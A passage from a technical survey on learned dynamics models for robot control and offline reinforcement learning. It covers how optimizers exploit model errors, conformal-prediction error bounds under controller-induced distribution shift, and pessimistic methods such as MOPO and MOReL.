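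Preferences carry so little information that, when the questions were spread evenly over possible starting states, a model needed about a million answers to match one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. *RENEW* therefore concentrates its questions on states where an ensemble of three networks disagrees. For the main test, the researchers trained maze models on 500 transitions per network and then used 1,600 answers to repair them. The table gives the percentage of transitions the model predicted correctly.

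| Maze size | Before repair | Questions spread evenly | *RENEW* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, evenly spread questions made the model worse than before, while *RENEW* improved it.

In these tests, a program that knew the true dynamics supplied the answers instead of people, so the results leave out human mistakes. The experiments measured prediction error and uncertainty, but not the return of a policy optimized on the repaired model. That return matters because a single remaining error may be enough for an optimizer to exploit. If each of the 100 cells in a 10 × 10 maze allows four moves, 97.2 per cent accuracy still leaves about 11 wrong predictions, and one of them could wrongly show a gap in a wall.

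### Physical robots

Evidence from physical robots is mostly qualitative. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) reviewed work in which robots planned with a learned video-prediction model. They report that performance was inconsistent because the planner could exploit inaccuracies in both the model and the reward function. This observation therefore does not separate the effects of model exploitation from those of reward hacking.

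*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) reports a clearer case, in which a Unitree G1 humanoid robot had to grasp a box by a semi-soft handle and lift it. The policy found physically impossible behaviour in the learned model that increased its reward. The researchers then ran this policy on the real robot and retrained the model on the recordings. This remedy is close to DAgger's, because the new data come from the states this policy visits. In a visual comparison of rollouts, the retrained model no longer made the same errors. Like the vanishing fireballs, the case shows that exploitation occurred but not how much it reduced performance.

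*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) comes close to providing the missing comparison with unoptimized policies. It tested three existing robot policies on three tabletop tasks, such as putting a banana in a box, with 5 runs on the real robot and 11 in the model for each policy and task. The policies generally got further in the model than in reality, and exploitation can't explain the gap because none of them had trained in the model. *VLAW* (2026) offers a likelier explanation, attributing the over-optimism of such models to training data that consist mostly of successful demonstrations. To correct this, it adds recordings of the policy's own attempts, including the failures.

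When a robot policy trained in a model performs worse in reality, part of the shortfall may be unrelated to optimization. A fair estimate of exploitation would subtract the gap between model and real performance on the same tasks for policies not trained in the model.

Several recent papers report better policies after limiting the influence of bad simulated data. *WoVR* (2026) addresses rollouts that look plausible but break the laws of physics, and so reward the policy for successes that could not happen. According to the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), it starts rollouts from selected key frames to limit the build-up of error, much as MBPO starts from real states, and updates the model along with the policy. *WoVR* reports higher success rates in simulation and on several real robots. *HaWMPO* (2026) gives less weight to rollouts it estimates to be unreliable, which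 improved results on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. Reduced exploitation could explain these gains, but more accurate training data would raise success rates even if no policy had been exploiting model errors.

*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), another survey, calls exploitation the central risk of training robots in learned environments. It recommends testing whether policies rank in the same order in the model as in reality, as well as how realistic the model's predictions look.

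### What made exploitation larger or smaller

Long rollouts give an optimizer more errors to exploit, but how many steps a model stays accurate for depends on how it was trained. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared two models of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, on recorded data. Both predicted joint angles to within about 0.03 radians for 32 steps, the longest horizon used in training. One model's predicted pose had collapsed by step 96, while the other's error was only about 0.08 radians over 160 steps. No policy was being optimized against either model, so the comparison measures the opportunity for exploitation rather than its extent.

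A short horizon also shifts some of the risk to the learned value estimate that the planner needs for everything beyond the horizon, since that estimate can be wrong too. On a task in which a simulated dog runs, *Dream-MPC* found that the value estimates of an existing planner, TD-MPC2, were too high early in training and too low at the end.

Kurutach and colleagues, like Ha and Schmidhuber, trace exploitation to states with little data. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) reports an experiment on the ANYmal D robot that supports part of this explanation. The model's estimate of its own uncertainty correlated strongly with its prediction error over long rollouts, so the estimate can often help keep an optimizer away from regions where the model is inaccurate. But a correlation on recorded trajectories doesn't guarantee that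 the estimated uncertainty will be high at the particular errors an optimizer finds.

**Model capacity.** Kurutach and colleagues argue that flexible models such as deep networks make exploitation much worse, and their ensemble helped most on tasks with complex dynamics. This evidence is indirect, because harder tasks differ in more than the size of network they need. Simple models can also be exploited. The model in Bastani and colleagues' example was a straight line with one parameter, and the optimizer still chose the point where the line's error was largest.

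The swimmer run is the most direct evidence that stronger optimization worsens exploitation, since the gap grew as optimization continued on a fixed model. Kurutach and colleagues also found that stopping after a fixed number of updates worked well if they chose the right number. *Dream-MPC* reports that more gradient steps or a longer horizon lowered performance on some tasks, and tentatively attributes this to model error.

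*Physical AI* distinguishes planning with a model, which uses predictions to choose the next action, from training in one, which carries prediction errors into the policy and its value estimates. A planner that replans from the observed state at every step can recover from a false prediction before it does much harm. Replanning helps less when the model makes the same mistake each time. For example, if the model predicts that a robot can pass through a wall, the planner may choose to push against the wall at every step.

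## Error bounds meant to survive a change of controller

If an engineer can't predict which states a new controller will visit and doesn't want to restrict it in advance, they can instead use an error bound that stays valid wherever the controller goes. Such bounds exist, but each needs information the calibration data can't supply, such as a limit on how fast the error changes between measurements or the ratio between the new and old distributions of visited states.

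### One bound for a whole region

Suppose that ‖ε(x,u)‖ ≤ r for every permitted input and every state in a region D, and that the safe set C lies strictly inside D. Then any controller that meets the robust barrier condition with margin r keeps the plant in C, regardless of how the controller was obtained.

The bound holds only inside D, but the engineer can use it without circularity to prove that the plant stays there. To leave D, the plant would first have to leave C and cross the gap between C and the edge of D. The residual is at most r everywhere in D, and the barrier proof shows that the plant cannot leave C while that bound holds. The argument does not depend on the distribution of visited states, so neither a distribution shift nor an optimizer's search can break the bound.

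Finite data can't provide such a bound without a further assumption, because the residual could do anything between two measured points. The usual assumption is a Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving one unit in the space of states and inputs changes the residual by at most L. If R is the largest measured residual and η is the largest distance from any point in the region to the nearest measurement, then

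r = R + Lη.

Data can show that a proposed L is too small, but not that it is large enough. Halving η also takes about 2^m times as many measurements, where m is the number of states plus the number of inputs. A car with four states and two inputs needs 64 times as many, and a quadcopter with twelve states and four inputs needs about 65,000 times as many.

A valid regional bound can also be too large to use. In the scalar system from the discussion of exchangeability (model ẋ = u, plant ẋ = −(1 + x)u, safe states x ≥ 0), suppose |u| ≤ ū. The residual has size (2 + x)|u|, so the smallest valid bound for x between 0 and 1 is 3ū. At x = 0, the barrier condition then requires u ≥ 3ū, which is three times the largest permitted input. Changing γ doesn't help, because γ multiplies x, which is zero there. Nor does a stricter input limit, because the bound shrinks in the same proportion.

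Yet this plant is easy to keep safe, since it doesn't move when u = 0. The constant bound rules out even zero input, because it assigns every input the error of the largest input. A bound of 3|u| is also valid on 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and it turns the condition into u + γx ≥ 3|u|, which zero input meets at every safe state. But to use this bound, the engineer has to know that the error goes to zero as the input does, and calibration runs at a constant −0.3 can't show that.

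### Worst case over states, probability over rooms

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, take the worst case over states but treat the robot's surroundings probabilistically. Their four-legged robot has to cross unfamiliar rooms full of chairs. A pre-trained neural network turns depth-camera images into boxes around the chairs, and a planner keeps the robot out of the boxes. The error is therefore in perception, not dynamics, and occurs when part of a chair sticks out of its box. This error depends on where the robot stands, so a new planner can lead the robot to viewpoints from which the network does badly.

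The calibration has four steps:

1. Draw 400 simulated rooms at random, each 8 metres square with one to five chairs.
2. In each room, compute the network's boxes from the same 2,000 robot positions.
3. Give the room a single score, the smallest enlargement of the boxes that makes them contain every visible chair from all 2,000 positions.
4. Use a high quantile of the 400 scores as the enlargement in new rooms.

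The target was for the boxes to be large enough in 85 per cent of new rooms. To be 99 per cent confident of this with 400 rooms, one has to take roughly the 89 per cent quantile, which enlarged the boxes by 0.75 metres on each side.

The planner doesn't affect the rooms, because the chairs are in place before the robot moves and don't react to it. New rooms therefore remain exchangeable with the calibration rooms under any planner. If the planner builds its paths from the same 2,000 positions, it also can't select positions that the score ignores. The guarantee covers any such planner that stays in space known to be free and avoids states from which a collision is inevitable.

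Boxes this large would block much of the room, so the robot marks space as occupied only where the boxes from its successive views overlap. This is safe because the bound holds for all positions at once, and if every box contains the chair, their overlap does too.

Dixit and colleagues also calibrated a baseline that averages the error over positions as well as rooms, which gave an enlargement of only 0.05 metres. They counted a misdetection whenever the robot's map showed part of a chair as free space. In 100 new rooms, the baseline exceeded the permitted misdetection rate at every level they tried, while the worst-case method stayed below it.

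They then changed one planner setting, the weight on the estimated cost of reaching the goal, and measured the resulting shift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the states the robot visited and those used for calibration.

| Calibration | Planner weight | Divergence | Misdetections | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over positions | 1 | 2.09 | 54% | 14% |
| Average over positions | 10 | 2.72 | 64% | 2% |
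| Worst case over positions | 1 | 1.48 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst case over positions | 10 | 2.04 | 2% | 0% |

Dixit and colleagues conclude that larger shifts lead to more misdetections. The table supports this only weakly, since a rise from 54 to 64 in 100 rooms could be chance. The baseline's collisions fell as its misdetections rose, which is possible because the robot does not drive into every chair it misdetects. The table shows more clearly that the baseline exceeded the 15 per cent limit, misdetecting chairs in more than half the rooms.

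Both methods ran on the physical robot in 30 chair layouts, with enlargements of 0.73 and 0.02 metres. The worst-case method was safe in 90 per cent of trials. The baseline had misdetections in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. That difference is too large to be chance, but three failures in 30 trials are compatible with a true failure rate from about 2 to 27 per cent, so the trials can't confirm the 15 per cent limit. The real rooms also held four to eight chairs, more than most of the calibration rooms, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them.

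Because of the extra caution, the robot reached its goal slightly less often in simulation than with the baselines. A better network reduces this drop in success. With 200 rooms for fine-tuning the network and another 200 for calibration, the enlargement was 0.64 metres and the robot reached its goal in 94 per cent of rooms. With 300 rooms for fine-tuning and only 100 for calibration, the enlargement rose to 0.93 metres and the success rate fell to 76 per cent, because a small calibration set requires a more cautious quantile.

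To apply the same idea to a dynamics model, an engineer would replace the rooms with a population of plants, such as cars with different loads and tyres. Each car's score would be its largest residual over the whole region, and the resulting bound would hold for a new car from the same population under any controller. But finding the largest residual for even one car requires a smoothness assumption and dense measurements, and the engineer would have to do this for every car. Dixit and colleagues could score a room because a simulator can put the robot anywhere and has the exact position of every chair.

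### Reweighting the old data

If a new controller meets the same situations as the old one but in different proportions, the old errors are still informative. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction, which weights each old error score by how much more or less common its situation will become.

Let w(z) be the probability density of situation z under the new distribution divided by its density under the old one. Ordinary conformal prediction gives each of the n old scores, and the added +∞, a weight of 1/(n + 1). The weighted version gives the i-th score the weight

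p_i = w(z_i) / (w(z_1) + … + w(z_n) + w(z_new)),

and gives +∞ the same expression with w(z_new) on top. The bound r is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. The formula comes from the usual rank argument with unequal chances. If someone shuffled the n + 1 situations together, p_i would be the probability that the i-th was the new one.

Coverage is at least 1 − α under four conditions. The ratio w must be correct, up to a constant factor. The distribution of errors in a given situation must be unchanged. The new situation must be independent of the calibration data, and the new distribution of situations must not include any that were impossible under the old one.

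Suppose an engineer has records of 200 drives. The car only coasts in 190 of them, with residuals below 0.1, and brakes hard in the other ten, with residuals between 0.3 and 0.5. The new controller will brake hard on half its drives. At α = 0.1, the ordinary bound is the 181st smallest residual, which comes from a coasting drive, so the bound fails on every drive with hard braking. The weighted version gives each braking drive a weight of w = 10 (50 per cent divided by 5 per cent) and each coasting drive w = 0.53. For a new drive with hard braking, the bound r is then the ninth smallest of the ten braking residuals.

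This bound is valid, but it depends on ten drives. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Here it gives 38 instead of 200.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables. They created an artificial shift in two of the variables and repeated the experiment on 5,000 random splits of the data, with a target coverage of 90 per cent. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 82.2 per cent of the shifted cases on average, and intervals with the true weights covered 90.8 per cent. Coverage varied more from split to split than without a shift, and the smaller effective sample size fully explained the extra variation.

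Controllers are a harder case. If the score belongs to a whole trajectory, the ratio has to compare whole trajectories, and two deterministic policies may have none in common. If both policies add random noise to their inputs, the plant's own behaviour cancels from the ratio, which leaves a product over time steps:

w = product of π_dep(u_t | x_t) / π_cal(u_t | x_t).

The engineer knows every factor, but their product soon becomes very large or very small. Suppose the noise is normally distributed, and the new policy shifts the input by 0.3 standard deviations of that noise at every step. Over 50 steps, the effective sample size falls by a factor of about 90. The engineer's 200 calibration runs are then equivalent to about two, fewer than the nine that α = 0.1 requires. The formula also uses the new trajectory's weight, which is unknown until the run ends, but the controller needs r from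 the start.

### Why an estimated ratio weakens the guarantee

An engineer who doesn't know the ratio can estimate it by training a classifier to tell new situations from old ones. If the classifier gives a situation probability p̂ of being new, the estimated ratio is p̂/(1 − p̂), up to a constant factor. In the wing-section experiment, weights estimated this way gave an average coverage of 91.0 per cent, whether the classifier was logistic regression or a random forest.

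This test was favourable because it used only five variables and logistic regression had exactly the right form for the artificial shift. The random forests sometimes gave a situation a probability of 1 of being new, which would have made its weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited the forests' probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

The theorem requires the true ratio of the new distribution to the old one. With an estimate ŵ from separate data, the coverage guarantee holds for the distribution whose ratio to the old one is ŵ. Coverage under the real new distribution can be lower by as much as the total variation distance between it and the distribution implied by ŵ. The estimate is usually worst where the old data are sparse, which is also where the weights for a new controller are likely to be largest.

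A classifier also needs examples of new situations. Tibshirani and colleagues consider problems where covariates are plentiful and outcomes are missing, but a recording of a controller's states and inputs also contains the residuals. So, as with the total variation distance, test runs that could estimate the ratio could instead calibrate a new bound directly. Simulated runs on the learned model could replace real ones, but they come from the wrong distribution wherever the model is wrong.

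Even with exact weights, the 1 − α coverage is an average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies guarantees for the particular calibration set an engineer has. In one example, the ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 elsewhere. Any guarantee that scales with the largest ratio is then only as strong as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, so 200 runs would count as fewer than ten. The paper shows that using a suitably higher level for the weighted quantile gives a bound that holds, with a chosen confidence, for the calibration set at hand.

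When the ratio is known, a method by Park and colleagues also gives such a guarantee. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) describes how the method keeps each old case with a probability proportional to its ratio, so the remaining cases form a smaller sample from the new distribution. The 2022 paper reports no equivalent result for weighted conformal prediction with an unknown ratio.

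The engineer doesn't always have to know in advance which shift will occur. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) gives a bound that has the required coverage for every ratio in a class the engineer chooses. A single calibration could then serve several candidate controllers. But each ratio in the class only reweights the old distribution, so the guarantee doesn't extend to states the old policy could never reach.

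### Shifts that the learner causes

A controller designed from r also violates the requirement that the new situation be independent of the calibration data. Fannjiang and colleagues extended the weights to handle a single choice that depends on the data, and *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* extends them to a sequence of such choices. The weight of a data point is still the probability that it was the last to arrive, but the calculation covers every order in which the points could have arrived.

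This works for any joint distribution that has a density, but the engineer would have to know the density, and n + 1 points have (n + 1)! possible orders. Both problems become easier if the outcome for a given input follows a fixed distribution. The outcome probabilities then cancel, leaving the probability with which the learner chose each input, which the learner's selection rule specifies. After ten choices that follow 32 initial data points, the exact weights still involve about 5 × 10¹⁵ terms. Counting only the last three choices reduces this to 68,880 terms.

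In simulated protein design over ten rounds, weights based on the last three or four choices kept coverage at the target, while the unweighted and one-step methods fell below it. But some of the intervals were infinitely wide. The researchers obtained reliably finite ones only by limiting how far the learner's choices could shift the distribution. They describe a dilemma, because control involves change but statistics requires consistency.

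In these experiments, the learner chose every input from a fixed library with known probabilities. A feedback controller chooses only u, and the plant determines the next x, whose density the engineer doesn't know. The method therefore carries over only to controllers that randomize their inputs, and over long runs it has the same problem with extreme products of ratios.

### Weighting by distance

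*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) applies weighted conformal prediction to a dynamics model without density ratios. It weights each calibration point in proportion to ρ^d, where d is the point's distance from the planned state and input and ρ is at most 1, so nearby errors count more. The result is an ellipsoid around the predicted next state. The controller uses these ellipsoids to compute a tube of states that the plant could reach over the next 15 steps, and plans so that the whole tube avoids obstacles.

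Since the weights aren't density ratios, the guarantee of Tibshirani and colleagues doesn't apply. Srinivasan and colleagues instead use the theorem of Barber and colleagues, which allows any fixed weights but lowers the guaranteed coverage by an amount that depends on how much the error distributions differ. They assume that the total variation distance between the error distributions at two points is at most κ times the distance between the points. At the planned point, the loss of coverage is at most 2κ times the weighted average distance to the calibration data, with a further term for the width of the tube.

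This assumption is demanding. The experiments allow a failure probability of 0.1 over 15 steps, or about 0.0067 per step. If the calibration data are 5 units away on average, κ must be below 0.0007 to keep the loss within that amount. The assumption also fits poorly with the paper's deterministic plant, because the total variation distance between two different fixed errors is 1 no matter how close they are. It makes more sense for errors that are random at each point, like those in the paper's numerical illustration.

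A second neural network predicts how the errors spread in different directions. This prediction determines the ellipsoid's shape, while the weighted calibration errors determine its size. Doubling the predicted spread in every direction would halve the scores and leave the ellipsoid unchanged. In the car experiments ρ was 0.97, so a point 10 units from the planned point still counted 74 per cent as much as one at the planned point, and the bound could grow only slowly as the car moved away from the data.

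That may explain what happened in the hardest car test. Srinivasan and colleagues trained and calibrated on positions 6 to 12 metres to either side of a central strip, then drove the simulated car inside the strip, where an added force steered it towards an obstacle. The errors at first lay outside the ellipsoids, then gradually came back inside as the controller added its own observed errors to the calibration set. They came back faster with 2,250 calibration points from the old region than with 4,250. Srinivasan and colleagues also note that adding errors from the current run may break the independence their theorem assumes.

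The car still reached its goal reliably, and the method also did better in other tests. In ten runs across a gap in the training data, it had no failures, compared with one for a version with spherical bounds and two for a controller without margins. On a simulated quadcopter, it succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 4 of 10 without margins, and one of its two failures was numerical and caused no collision. These results are encouraging, but ten runs per test provide little evidence about a failure probability of 0.1.

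### A separate bound for each part of the input space

Wang and colleagues bound errors in predicting pedestrians, assuming that the car's own dynamics are known exactly. They divide the predictor's input space into cells and compute a bound for each. Inputs within a cell may still be distributed differently under the new policy than under the old one, so they assume that the error distribution changes by at most λ, in total variation, for each unit of distance between inputs. If Δ is the largest distance between two points in a cell, the old and new error distributions within the cell differ by at most λΔ. They then apply the correction for a known total variation distance, taking the 1 − α + λΔ quantile of the cell's old errors as its bound.

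Coverage holds within every cell, so it doesn't depend on how often the new policy visits each one. The difficulty is getting enough errors in each cell. Smaller cells reduce λΔ but contain fewer errors, and a cell the old policy never entered has no bound. Wang and colleagues used 200,000 calibration samples. They acknowledge that λ can be very large where behaviour changes abruptly, such as where a pedestrian switches from yielding to crossing.

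Separate bounds also help with the circular dependence between bound and controller, because each plan uses the bound of the cell it falls in. The algorithm optimizes a plan with fixed bounds, looks up the bounds for the new plan's cell, and optimizes again. If a plan violates the bounds of its own cell, the algorithm returns to the previous plan, which satisfied the bounds of its cell.

In simulations of a car at a pedestrian crossing, the collision rate was about 3.5 per cent with λ = 0, which is ordinary conformal prediction within each cell. As Wang and colleagues raised λ, the rate fell to 0.3 per cent. This shows that a larger margin prevents collisions. It doesn't show that the correction has the right size, because even the uncorrected collision rate was far below the permitted failure probability of 15 per cent per time step.

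Varying the cell size gave more specific evidence of distribution shift. With large cells, the many small errors from slow driving diluted the few large ones from fast driving, so the bound for speeds of 14 to 15 metres per second became too small, and collisions increased.

Adversarially robust conformal prediction also enlarges the bound to allow for a shift, but it bases the increase on a limit on how much a policy change can alter each score.

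### Adjusting the bound during a run

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about the shift and corrects the bound as errors come in. At each time step t, the controller uses the 1 − α_t quantile of past errors. Let e_t be 1 if the bound failed at that step and 0 if it held. Then

α_{t+1} = α_t + η(α − e_t),

where α is the target failure rate and η sets the speed of adjustment. After a failure, α_t falls and the bound grows. After each success, the bound shrinks a little.

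The guarantee follows from adding up this rule over N steps:

(number of failures)/N − α = (α_1 − α_{N+1})/(ηN).

The right-hand side becomes small because α_t can't drift far. Once α_t reaches zero, the bound is infinite and can't fail, so α_t rises again. Once it reaches 1, the bound always fails, so α_t falls. With α = α_1 = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the failure rate over 1,000 steps must lie between about 8 and 12 per cent, whatever the plant or controller does.

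That guarantee covers only the average over time, so a single run can still be unsafe. A useless rule that sets the bound to infinity on nine of every ten steps and to zero on the tenth would also achieve a 10 per cent failure rate. Wang and colleagues point out that the method reacts late, because it enlarges the bound only after observing errors. When it bounds forecasts several steps ahead, the bound doesn't change until the first forecasts can be checked.

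In their simulations with one model of the car, the controller with adaptive bounds succeeded in 92.5 to 97 per cent of runs, compared with 99.5 to 100 per cent for the controller with a bound for each cell. With the other model, both always succeeded. The two controllers also used different optimizers, which may explain part of the difference. Adaptive conformal inference also fell below its target coverage in the active-learning tests in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, where the learner chose which data to collect over 70 steps.

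Adaptive bounds suit dynamics models in one respect, because the controller can measure the residual soon after each step. They are least reliable just after a change of controller, when α_t still reflects the old controller. A failure rate of 10 per cent over 1,000 steps allows 100 failures, and the long-run guarantee can still hold if many of them come soon after the change.

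## Keeping the controller where the model has data

An engineer who lacks a usable error bound that covers every state can instead keep the controller away from states where the model is likely to be wrong. Most methods for doing this come from offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns a policy from recorded data alone. The methods differ in how they identify these states and in whether they forbid the policy from entering them or only penalize it for doing so.

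### A floor under the true value

Pessimism means ranking policies by a lower bound on their true value. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) derives such a bound by replacing the plant with the model one step at a time.

As before, V(π) is a policy's true value, V̂(π) is the value the model predicts, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and h = 1/(1 − β) is the effective horizon. Imagine running π on the model for the first j steps and on the plant from then on, and let W_j be the expected total discounted reward. Then W₀ is V(π), and W_j approaches V̂(π) as j grows, so

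V̂(π) − V(π) = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + …

Each bracket compares two runs that differ in a single transition, which comes from the model in one run and from the plant in the other. Both runs then continue on the plant, where the remaining reward is between 0 and h. Swapping the transition therefore changes the expected remaining reward by at most h times the total variation distance between the two distributions of the next state. Adding up the brackets, with discounting, gives

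V(π) ≥ V̂(π) − (h − 1) D(π),

where D(π) is the expected discounted sum of these distances along π's trajectories in the model. If the distance is δ at every step, D(π) is hδ, and the formula becomes the original simulation lemma.

A computer can generate the model's trajectories without running π on the plant, but the distances themselves are unknown. Suppose the engineer has an error estimate U(x,u) that is never smaller than the true distance, and let D_U(π) be the same sum with U in place of the distance. The penalized value

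Ṽ(π) = V̂(π) − (h − 1) D_U(π)

then never exceeds V(π). Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize it, because it is the value the model predicts when each step's reward is reduced by (h − 1)U(x,u).

Let π̃ be the policy with the highest penalized value and π′ any other policy. Then

V(π̃) ≥ Ṽ(π̃) ≥ Ṽ(π′) ≥ V(π′) − 2(h − 1) D_U(π′).

The factor of 2 appears because the model may underrate π′ by up to (h − 1)D_U(π′), and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again. If π′ is the policy that collected the data, the model should be accurate along its trajectories and the loss should be small, so the new policy is guaranteed to be almost as good as π′.

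Only the errors along π′ matter here, whereas Ross and Bagnell's limit for the batch method also depended on how well the data covered the new policy. DAgger removes that dependence by collecting new data, but pessimism doesn't need new data, provided that U is an upper bound.

The drawback is a heavy penalty. With β = 0.9, the factor h − 1 is 9. Suppose the old policy has a true value of 5 and U is 0.002 along its trajectories. The policy the optimizer chooses then loses at most 0.36 relative to the old one, so its true value is at least 4.64. Another policy with a predicted value of 9 and U = 0.05 at every step has a penalized value of only 4.5, so the optimizer rejects it, although its true value may well be 9.

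### Two algorithms from 2020

MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization) implements this argument by adding a penalty to MBPO, the method of short simulated rollouts. Each network in its ensemble predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state. The penalty is U, the largest of these standard deviations, multiplied by a weight the user chooses. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this U has no theoretical guarantee.

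MOPO had a higher average score than MBPO on 11 of 12 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots. A harder test used recordings of robots running forward to train policies for different tasks. The half-cheetah robot had to jump as it ran, and the four-legged ant had to run at a 30-degree angle. The table shows average returns with different penalties.

| Task | MOPO's penalty | Penalty on ensemble disagreement | Penalty on the true error | No penalty |
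|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, original task | 6,406 | 6,449 | 6,984 | 6,409 |
| Walker, original task | 1,916 | 1,924 | not available | 1,421 |
| Half-cheetah, jumping | 4,017 | 3,577 | 3,819 | −981 |
| Ant, 30 degrees | 2,531 | 2,256 | not available | 19 |

The penalty mattered most when the policy had to go beyond the data. On the jumping task, results without the penalty varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 5,625. With the penalty, both new policies outscored the best recorded run for their task (1,809 for jumping and 2,312 for the ant).

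*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. It divides state-input pairs into known ones, where the model's error is at most some small amount, and unknown ones. In the modified model, any unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and where every step earns a large negative reward. A MOPO policy can take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, but a MOReL policy that takes one such step in the model receives the HALT penalty at every step afterward.

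MOReL's theorem also gives a lower bound on a policy's true value. The policy's value in the modified model exceeds its true value by at most the sum of two terms, one for the model's error in the known region and one for the error in the distribution of initial states. Both terms shrink as the data grow, but the learned policy can still fall short of the best policy by an amount that depends on how soon the best policy enters the unknown region. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor β is 0.99, this loss is at most 200 × 0.99^T, where T is the number of steps before the best policy enters that region. The bound is about 1.3 for T = 500 and about 181 for T = 10, which is nearly the whole range of possible values.

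In practice, MOReL trains four networks and treats a transition as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold. It had the best result on 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset. Kidambi and colleagues also ran the same optimizer on the learned model without HALT. On three of the four robots, the resulting policy's real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred steps of policy improvement, while MOReL's kept rising or levelled off.

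### When the error estimate is wrong

The floor holds only if U is an upper bound on the error, and in both algorithms U comes from networks trained on the same data as the model. With the value error b(π) = V̂(π) − V(π), the penalized value is

Ṽ(π) = V(π) + [b(π) − (h − 1) D_U(π)].

A valid U makes the bracket zero or negative for every policy, so no search can find an overrated one. If U is too small in some places, the optimizer's curse returns, and the search favours policies that the model overrates by more than U allows for.

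Ensemble disagreement can miss an error completely. In the scalar example, every network in an ensemble could learn ẋ = 0.3(1 + x), which fits the data but ignores the input. At x = 0 and u = 1.34, they would all predict that x rises at 0.3 per second, although it falls at 1.34 per second. The networks would agree at every input, so MOReL would classify this transition as known.

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) measured how well several penalties ranked the model's true errors. They first tested each model on data that other policies had collected. Then they trained policies on the model without a penalty, selected the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their model-generated transitions in the real simulator. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the penalty puts all the errors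 in the right order.

| Penalty | Half-cheetah, other policies' data | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO's | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| MOReL's | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The ranking got much worse for the half-cheetah but not for the hopper. The test may even be too favourable to the penalties, because its policies had exploited the model with no penalty in place, so nothing pushed them towards errors that the penalties fail to detect. Lu and colleagues also found that successful penalties can be low far from the data. This is harmless where the model generalizes well, since the penalty is supposed to measure the model's error rather than distance from the data.

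U can rank errors well and still be too small. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested the ensemble from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, which applies a MOPO-style penalty to a four-legged robot. At 100 steps, the length of the method's simulated rollouts, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. But only 4.6 per cent of errors were smaller than one standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions, compared with 68 per cent for a correctly scaled normal distribution.

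Singh traces the shortfall to three causes. Even one step ahead, the errors are larger than the disagreement among the five networks implies. The networks share most of their layers, which limits how much they can disagree. The released code also feeds their average prediction back to all five at every step, so their differences don't build up as the error does. Letting each network continue from its own predictions raised the figure from 4.6 to 33 per cent.

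The user can correct a constant error in scale by choosing a larger penalty weight, but one weight can't correct an error that grows along the rollout. Singh rescaled the disagreement separately for each prediction length. This corrected the share of errors within one standard deviation but not the share within two, so large errors were still more common than the ensemble implied. The tests covered one robot with one gait, and Singh trained no policy, so they don't show how much the wrong scale would reduce a policy's performance.

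Other recent papers also differ on whether ensembles can reliably detect unfamiliar data. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) reports that ensembles often classify unfamiliar samples as familiar, and proposes a detector based on a diffusion model. *UNIQ* (2026) argues that disagreement among ensemble members reliably indicates unfamiliar data, but that its scale depends on the task, so it corrects the scale with conformal calibration. A scale calibrated on old data may still be wrong under a new policy, for the same reason that a residual bound may be.

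The best evidence for ensembles comes from policies trained against the penalty itself. Throughout MOReL's training, the policy's value in the modified model closely followed its true value and never exceeded it by much. In MOPO's jumping task, a penalty based on the true error did no better than one based on the learned estimate. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a method that stops rollouts where the networks disagree. Without that check, the method did worse than its MBPO baseline. These results show that an imperfect U can prevent much of the exploitation on simulated robots, but they don't supply the upper bound that the guarantee needs.

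### Offline methods in 2025 and 2026

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) write in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that most offline algorithms still penalize unfamiliar states and inputs or keep rollouts short. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, drops the penalty. It treats the ensemble as a sample of plants that could have produced the data, and trains a policy with memory to do well on average across them. It performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods on 33 datasets and set new records on seven.

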